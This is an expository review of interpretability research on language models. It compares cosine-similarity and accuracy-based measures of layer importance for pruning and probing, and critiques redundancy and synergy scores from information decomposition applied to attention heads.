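Researchers often judge a layer's importance by how much it changes its input. The usual score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, averaged over tokens. The score is zero if the layer doesn't change the direction of the stream. ShortGPT, a pruning method, removes the layers with the lowest scores first.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that, for any labelled dataset without duplicate inputs, there is a transformer that answers every example correctly but gets every one wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer's score can be arbitrarily small.

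The proof uses a small change that later layers amplify. Suppose the stream enters a layer as (100, 0, 0), and the layer changes the second entry to 1 if the answer is "yes" and to −1 if it is "no". The layer's score is only 0.00005, even though this change fully encodes the answer. The next layer changes the third entry from 0 to 100, but no later layer uses that entry. Removing this second layer would not change the output, yet its score is 0.29, almost 6,000 times as high as the first layer's.

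Something similar happens in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo has a low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66 percent across ten datasets. Over the middle layers, the correlation between the score and the loss of accuracy was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The score missed the exact rank of 93.8 percent of layers, which is barely better than chance, since a random ranking of 28 layers would miss 96.4 percent on average.

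Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring the loss of accuracy directly:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with the layer − chance).

If accuracy without the layer is below chance, the numerator counts as zero. On a task with four options, where chance is 25 percent, a layer whose removal lowers accuracy from 80 to 58 percent has a relevance of 1 − 33/55 = 0.4. A negative value means the model does better without the layer.

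By this measure, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task, whereas the cosine scores were similar across tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41 percent on a maths dataset and 1 percent on a programming dataset. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25 percent on the maths dataset but lowered it by 6 percent on the programming one.

### Choosing a layer to reuse, prune or interpret

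The last layer is a convenient default for reuse on a new task, but often not the best choice. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. They probed eight points within each layer, such as the output of attention and the hidden activations of the feed-forward network, and compared each with the residual stream after the last layer.

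The possible gain was small on familiar images and larger on unusual ones. For one version of the vision model DINOv2, using the best location raised accuracy from 99.6 to 99.7 percent on flowers, but from 59.6 to 68.0 percent on simple drawings. Across 18 datasets, the gain rose with task difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.87). The best layer also moved earlier when the researchers corrupted the test images more severely. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) likewise attributes the weakness of final layers in vision transformers to a mismatch between the training data and the new task.

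These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best location using test accuracy. They also suggest fixed locations that need no search. For vision models, they recommend the hidden activations of the last feed-forward network, which recovered 42 percent of the possible gain. For language models, they recommend the normalized input to the feed-forward network at 60 percent depth, which recovered 86 percent. Part of the advantage in vision may come from width, because a feed-forward network usually has more hidden neurons than the residual stream has entries, which gives the probe more features.

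Pruning needs a different test because the rest of the network must keep working without the layer. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B by repeatedly dropping the part with the lowest relevance and remeasuring the others, since removing one layer can make another more or less important. When they pruned separately for each of eight benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 70.0 to 67.5 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for pruning by cosine similarity.

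The accuracy-based method took an average of 4.6 hours, compared with nine minutes for cosine similarity. The accuracy-based method also depends on the examples used to measure relevance. When these came from C4, a collection of web text, average accuracy on the benchmarks fell to 50.2 percent. Another option is to improve the similarity measure. *StructLens* (2026) compares layers by the tree-like structure of relationships among their tokens, which worked better than ordinary similarity for pruning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

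The choice of pruning method matters less if the model is trained further afterward. When Hinostroza and colleagues retrained their pruned models, even those missing a random quarter of their layers were competitive. With half of the layers removed, the accuracy-based method scored 42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect accuracy, compared with 31 for cosine similarity and 21 for random removal.

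Probe scores and update sizes can both mislead when choosing which layers to interpret. A tunnel layer may have an excellent probe score because an earlier layer built the representation, and a layer like OLMo's sixteenth may make a small but essential update. Comparing probes on neighbouring layers can show where the information becomes readable, and patching at particular token positions can then test whether the model uses it there. Removing a whole layer is a cruder test. If performance drops sharply, the model depends on that layer for the task, but the layer may be supplying the information, moving it between positions or only keeping the activations at the size that later layers need.

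## Components that preserve information and components that combine it

Removing a head or a layer can show that a network needs it, but not whether it passes information on or combines several pieces into something new. Some researchers try to distinguish these two functions by measuring redundancy and synergy. They treat redundancy, the information that several components share, as a sign of preservation, and synergy, the information that exists only in their joint state, as a sign of combination.

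### How many neurons must be read together

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, introduced a measure called representational complexity, which they published in its final form in 2023. They divide a layer's information about the class into parts. For each part they count the neurons in the smallest group that reveals it. The complexity is the average of these counts, weighted by the number of bits in each part. For two neurons, redundant and unique information take one neuron to read and synergy takes two, so

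C = (R + U₁ + U₂ + 2S) / (R + U₁ + U₂ + S).

The copying layer, where each neuron holds the class, has a complexity of 1. The encrypted layer, where the class can be read only from both neurons together, has a complexity of 2. A layer with one bit of each of the four parts would have a complexity of 5/4, or 1.25.

A one-hot code, in which each neuron is active for a single class, has a complexity of 1. A code based on XOR had a complexity of 1.89, and one based on the parity of three neurons had a complexity of 2.83. These values are slightly below 2 and 3 because the decomposition assigns some of the information to smaller groups of neurons.

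Combining information lowers the complexity. If the message is whether two coins match and each coin has its own neuron, the complexity is 2. A neuron in the next layer that computes whether they match lowers it to 1, whereas a layer that only copied the two coins' states would leave it at 2.

Ehrlich and colleagues measured complexity in small networks whose neurons could take only a few values, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The complexity fell from layer to layer and during training. Related measures they computed for comparison did not put the layers in order. In the University of Göttingen's *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), Ehrlich says the neurons become more specialized towards the output, which makes the information easier to read.

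The full calculation works only for very small layers because the number of parts grows so quickly. Two neurons give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Ehrlich and colleagues could decompose layers of up to five neurons directly. For larger layers they group neurons or take samples, but they warn that analyses of pairs and samples can mislead. If the message is the parity of three neurons, for example, no pair of them has any information about it. The studies of language models described below all work with pairs or triples of components.

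### Two heads over successive tokens

Representational complexity concerns a chosen message and one moment. Integrated information decomposition concerns what two components carry from one moment to the next. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, developed it for systems such as brains and markets. If A and B are the states of two components now, and A′ and B′ their states one step later, the method divides up

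I(A,B; A′,B′).

At each step, information may be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic. Each of these four kinds may stay the same or turn into any of the others, which gives 16 parts. For example, information that was unique to A and becomes redundant has been copied to B.

Studies of language models use two of the parts as scores. The preservation score is the information that is redundant at both steps, and the combination score is the information that is synergistic at both steps. In a pure case of the latter, someone tosses two coins again at every step in such a way that matching coins always match again. Neither coin's past predicts either coin's future, and only the match persists, which can be seen only by looking at both coins.

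Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, spell out the calculation for attention heads:

1. The model generates an answer, and the researchers record each head's output vector at every new token.
2. They reduce each vector to its norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each head now has one number per token.
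3. They rescale each series to an average of zero and a variance of one.
4. For every pair of heads, they estimate the information that the two norms at one token provide about the two norms at the next, treating all four as Gaussian.
5. They extract the two scores and average them over all pairs that include a given head.
6. They subtract the head's preservation score from its combination score.

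The fourth step only needs correlations. For two Gaussian variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits.

The fifth step needs a definition of redundancy, because information theory supplies 15 equations for the 16 parts. Zhang and colleagues use the minimum mutual information, which takes the redundancy of several sources to be the information in the weakest one. The preservation score is then

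min{I(A;A′), I(A;B′), I(B;A′), I(B;B′)}.

Suppose the four correlations are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The weakest, 0.5, gives a score of 0.21 bits, and raising any of the other three would not change it. The combination score is the total minus the other 15 parts.

### The synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and to the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are alternative feed-forward networks, and the model selects a few of them for each token. The models wrote 100-token responses to prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to imagining how humans might live underwater.

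Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. The average difference per layer formed an inverted U across the network. Heads in the middle layers ranked high for synergy, while those in early and late layers ranked high for redundancy. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core.

In saved versions of Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

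They then removed heads from most to least synergistic and compared the result with five random orders. Their measure of damage was the divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities p and the damaged model's probabilities q,

Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

which is zero if the two agree. Both models received the text that the original had written, so that an early mistake could not cause later ones. In all four models they tested, removing the synergistic heads or experts first changed the predictions more than removing them at random.

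A second test added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say redundancy should have this effect, since other copies can replace a damaged one. But if the noise reached all the heads that share a piece of information, no intact copy would remain and the model would lose that information. The mild effect may therefore mean that the information these heads share matters little for mathematics.

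They also trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5.0), with five runs for each condition. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that supervised training encourages memorization, which can use any part of the model.

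### The search for rules in the middle layers

Zhang and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Qwen3-8B while it answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They also report it in two other sizes of Qwen3, in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 3 12B. In the Gemma model, they cumulatively removed heads from all but the first and last layers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell most when they started with the combining heads, less with random heads and least with the preserving heads.

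This study reuses the norms and the same two parts of the decomposition, so it does not independently check the scores. Another of its experiments does not depend on the norms or the decomposition. The researchers wrote word sequences that follow one of six patterns, such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. One sequence might contain "cat dog dog cat" and another "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe on one vocabulary to recognize the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary.

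The probes did best in the middle layers, roughly where the combining heads were, and the identity of the last visible word became harder to read there. Recognizing ABBA requires comparing words at several positions, so the probe results are better evidence of combination than the scores are. But the probe results are for whole layers, so they do not show that the high-scoring heads do the comparing.

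The removal tests have a similar gap. Most high-scoring heads are in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers, so the damage may reflect depth instead of synergy. Gandikota and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of relay heads by drawing the random heads from the same layers. The training experiment has the same weakness, because choosing the more synergistic half of the heads also favours the middle layers.

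### When remembering scores as combining

Even without these gaps, the names of the two scores do not describe them well. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) classifies both parts as storage, since the information stays where it was. Synergy that becomes unique to one component, such as an XOR of two inputs written into one component, is a separate part in this scheme, and neither score includes it.

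Four pairs of heads with only two possible states, 0 and 1, show what the scores detect. These values follow from the minimum-mutual-information definition:

| What the two heads do at each step | Preservation score | Combination score |
|---|---|---|
| both hold the same coin toss and keep it | 1 bit | 0 |
| both change at random, but a match stays a match and a mismatch a mismatch | 0 | 1 bit |
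| A changes to the XOR of A and B, and B changes at random | 0 | 0 |
| each holds its own independent coin toss and keeps it | 0 | 2 bits |

The third pair combines information but has a combination score of zero. The fourth pair only preserves information, and its two heads are unrelated, yet it has the highest combination score in the table.

The fourth result comes from the definition of redundancy. Each head provides one bit about the pair's next state. Redundancy is defined by comparing only these amounts, so one bit counts as redundant even though the two bits are different. Four of the other parts become negative to compensate, and the combination score rises to two bits. If the definition assigned no redundancy to independent heads, the score would be zero and each head would have one bit of preserved unique information. The dispute over Williams and Beer's measure began with the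 same problem of two independent coins.

Gaussian norms behave the same way. If each head's norm has a correlation of 0.8 with its own next value and none with the other head's values, the preservation score is zero and the combination score is 1.47 bits.

This suggests another reading of the synergistic core. The heads there may have norms that persist from token to token but vary independently of other heads, which could mean that they are specialized rather than combining information. Removing specialized heads would do more damage than removing others because no other head does the same work, so the removal tests fit both explanations equally well. Comparing the combination score with each head's correlation with itself across tokens and with other heads would help decide between them.

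### From a vector to its length

The norm of a head's output omits most of the information the head transmits. The vectors (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (5, 0) all have a norm of 5. If a head wrote the first for "yes" and the second for "no", the norm would be 5 either way and wouldn't indicate the answer. Similarly, the norm could be the same whichever of four image panels the head's output identified.

The norms of two heads can also be correlated without any message passing between them, for example if both heads produce larger outputs at punctuation marks. Mediano and colleagues note that the decomposition describes prediction, not causation, when it uses observational data, and warn that it may miss relevant effects when unobserved variables influence what happens next. In a language model, the norms of two heads leave out nearly everything that determines the next token's computation.

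Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification but consider it good enough for large-scale patterns. They left out ordinary feed-forward networks and name them as a subject for future work.

When Zhang and colleagues included feed-forward networks in an analysis by layer, the results changed. With the feed-forward updates alone, the scores shifted gradually from preservation in early layers to combination in later middle layers. When they added the attention updates, a more distinct middle region appeared.

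The pattern also varies between models. Combining heads are in the early to middle layers of Qwen3-4B, alternate with preserving heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and are widely scattered in Gemma 3 12B. Zhang and colleagues count all three patterns as support because the combining heads are not concentrated in the outermost layers. That requirement is weak because many different arrangements would meet it.

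*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a different method, measuring what three heads share beyond what their pairs account for. Every group of three it tested in the early layers of GPT-2, BERT and a third model was redundant. This agrees with the redundancy found in early layers, but it is not evidence about synergy in the middle layers.

### The comparison with the brain

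Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues based their analysis on a human brain study by Luppi and colleagues, which found redundancy mainly in sensory and motor regions and synergy in regions associated with complex thought. By this analogy, a language model's early layers would correspond to the sensory regions and its late layers to the motor regions.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the scores as connections in a network of heads. The synergy network had shorter routes between heads, and the redundancy network divided more clearly into groups. The brain data had shown the same contrast. They conclude that synergistic processing may be a fundamental property of intelligence.

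The resemblance between brains and language models is an analogy between two sets of statistics. Brain regions have their own dynamics in time, whereas the time steps in a language model are the tokens it writes. Both results also use the same definition of redundancy, so they could share its bias. In many systems, intelligent or not, parts near the input and output may vary together while parts in between vary more independently. Zhang and colleagues use the same measure but explicitly do not claim that language models and brains are equivalent.

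### The case for information decomposition

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) defend this approach, which Rosas also has a stake in as a co-author of the synergistic-core study. They argue that researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for so many different things that their claims can't be compared. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts have synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task, a proposal definite enough for critics to refute.

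Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the results for language models concern pairs of components, not larger groups. They also say that researchers choose the parts, outcome, time step and redundancy measure, and should justify these choices and test alternatives. They point out that the synergistic core pattern appeared with both heads and experts. They rank claims by strength, from detecting synergy to locating it, showing that it is a cause, controlling it and predicting its effects.

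They defend minimum mutual information as the standard choice for Gaussian variables, and say it gives an upper limit on redundancy in other cases. But the data fix the difference between redundancy and synergy, so a definition that gives the highest possible redundancy also gives the highest possible synergy. A positive result may therefore disappear under another definition. Riedl and Rosas cite a check with two redundancy measures for a study of cooperating AI agents, but not for the study of attention heads.

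Their criterion also requires information about a task outcome, while the head studies used the heads' own future norms. Riedl and Rosas do allow a weaker test of whether two parts have synergistic information about their joint future. With minimum mutual information, two unrelated coins that keep their values pass this test with one bit of synergy.

Another of their tests handles this case correctly. The researcher chooses a variable V that describes the whole system and calculates

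I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′),

where V′ is the value of V one step later and the sum runs over the parts Xₖ. A positive result means that the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do when their separate contributions are added up. For the two unrelated coins, with V as the pair, this gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the coins whose match persists, with V as the match, it gives one bit. The test needs no definition of redundancy, but shared information between the parts can push the result below zero and hide synergy. It also requires a sensible choice of V, which is not obvious for a language model that is writing a paragraph.

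Riedl and Rosas answer the objection that simpler measures would do by saying that they do not want to replace them. Decomposition explains what the simpler measures mix together, even where nobody can compute it in full. In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) also use decomposition to train neurons directly on goals stated as redundancy, unique information and synergy. In supervised learning, for instance, a neuron learns to output what its input and the correct label have in common. Because the neurons' goals are known, such networks could be used to test scores that are meant to recognize these roles.

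Riedl and Rosas also use the synergistic core to explain why models often work well without some of their middle layers. They suggest that the benchmarks in pruning studies rarely require a model to integrate separate facts, and that middle layers become indispensable when a task does. Hinostroza and colleagues found that a layer's importance depends strongly on the task, but they did not sort tasks by how much integration they require. An experiment could test the explanation by removing either high-scoring heads or random heads from the same layers, then comparing performance on tasks that require copying one fact with performance on tasks that require combining two. If Riedl and Rosas are right, the difference between removing high-scoring heads and removing random ones should be larger on the combining tasks.
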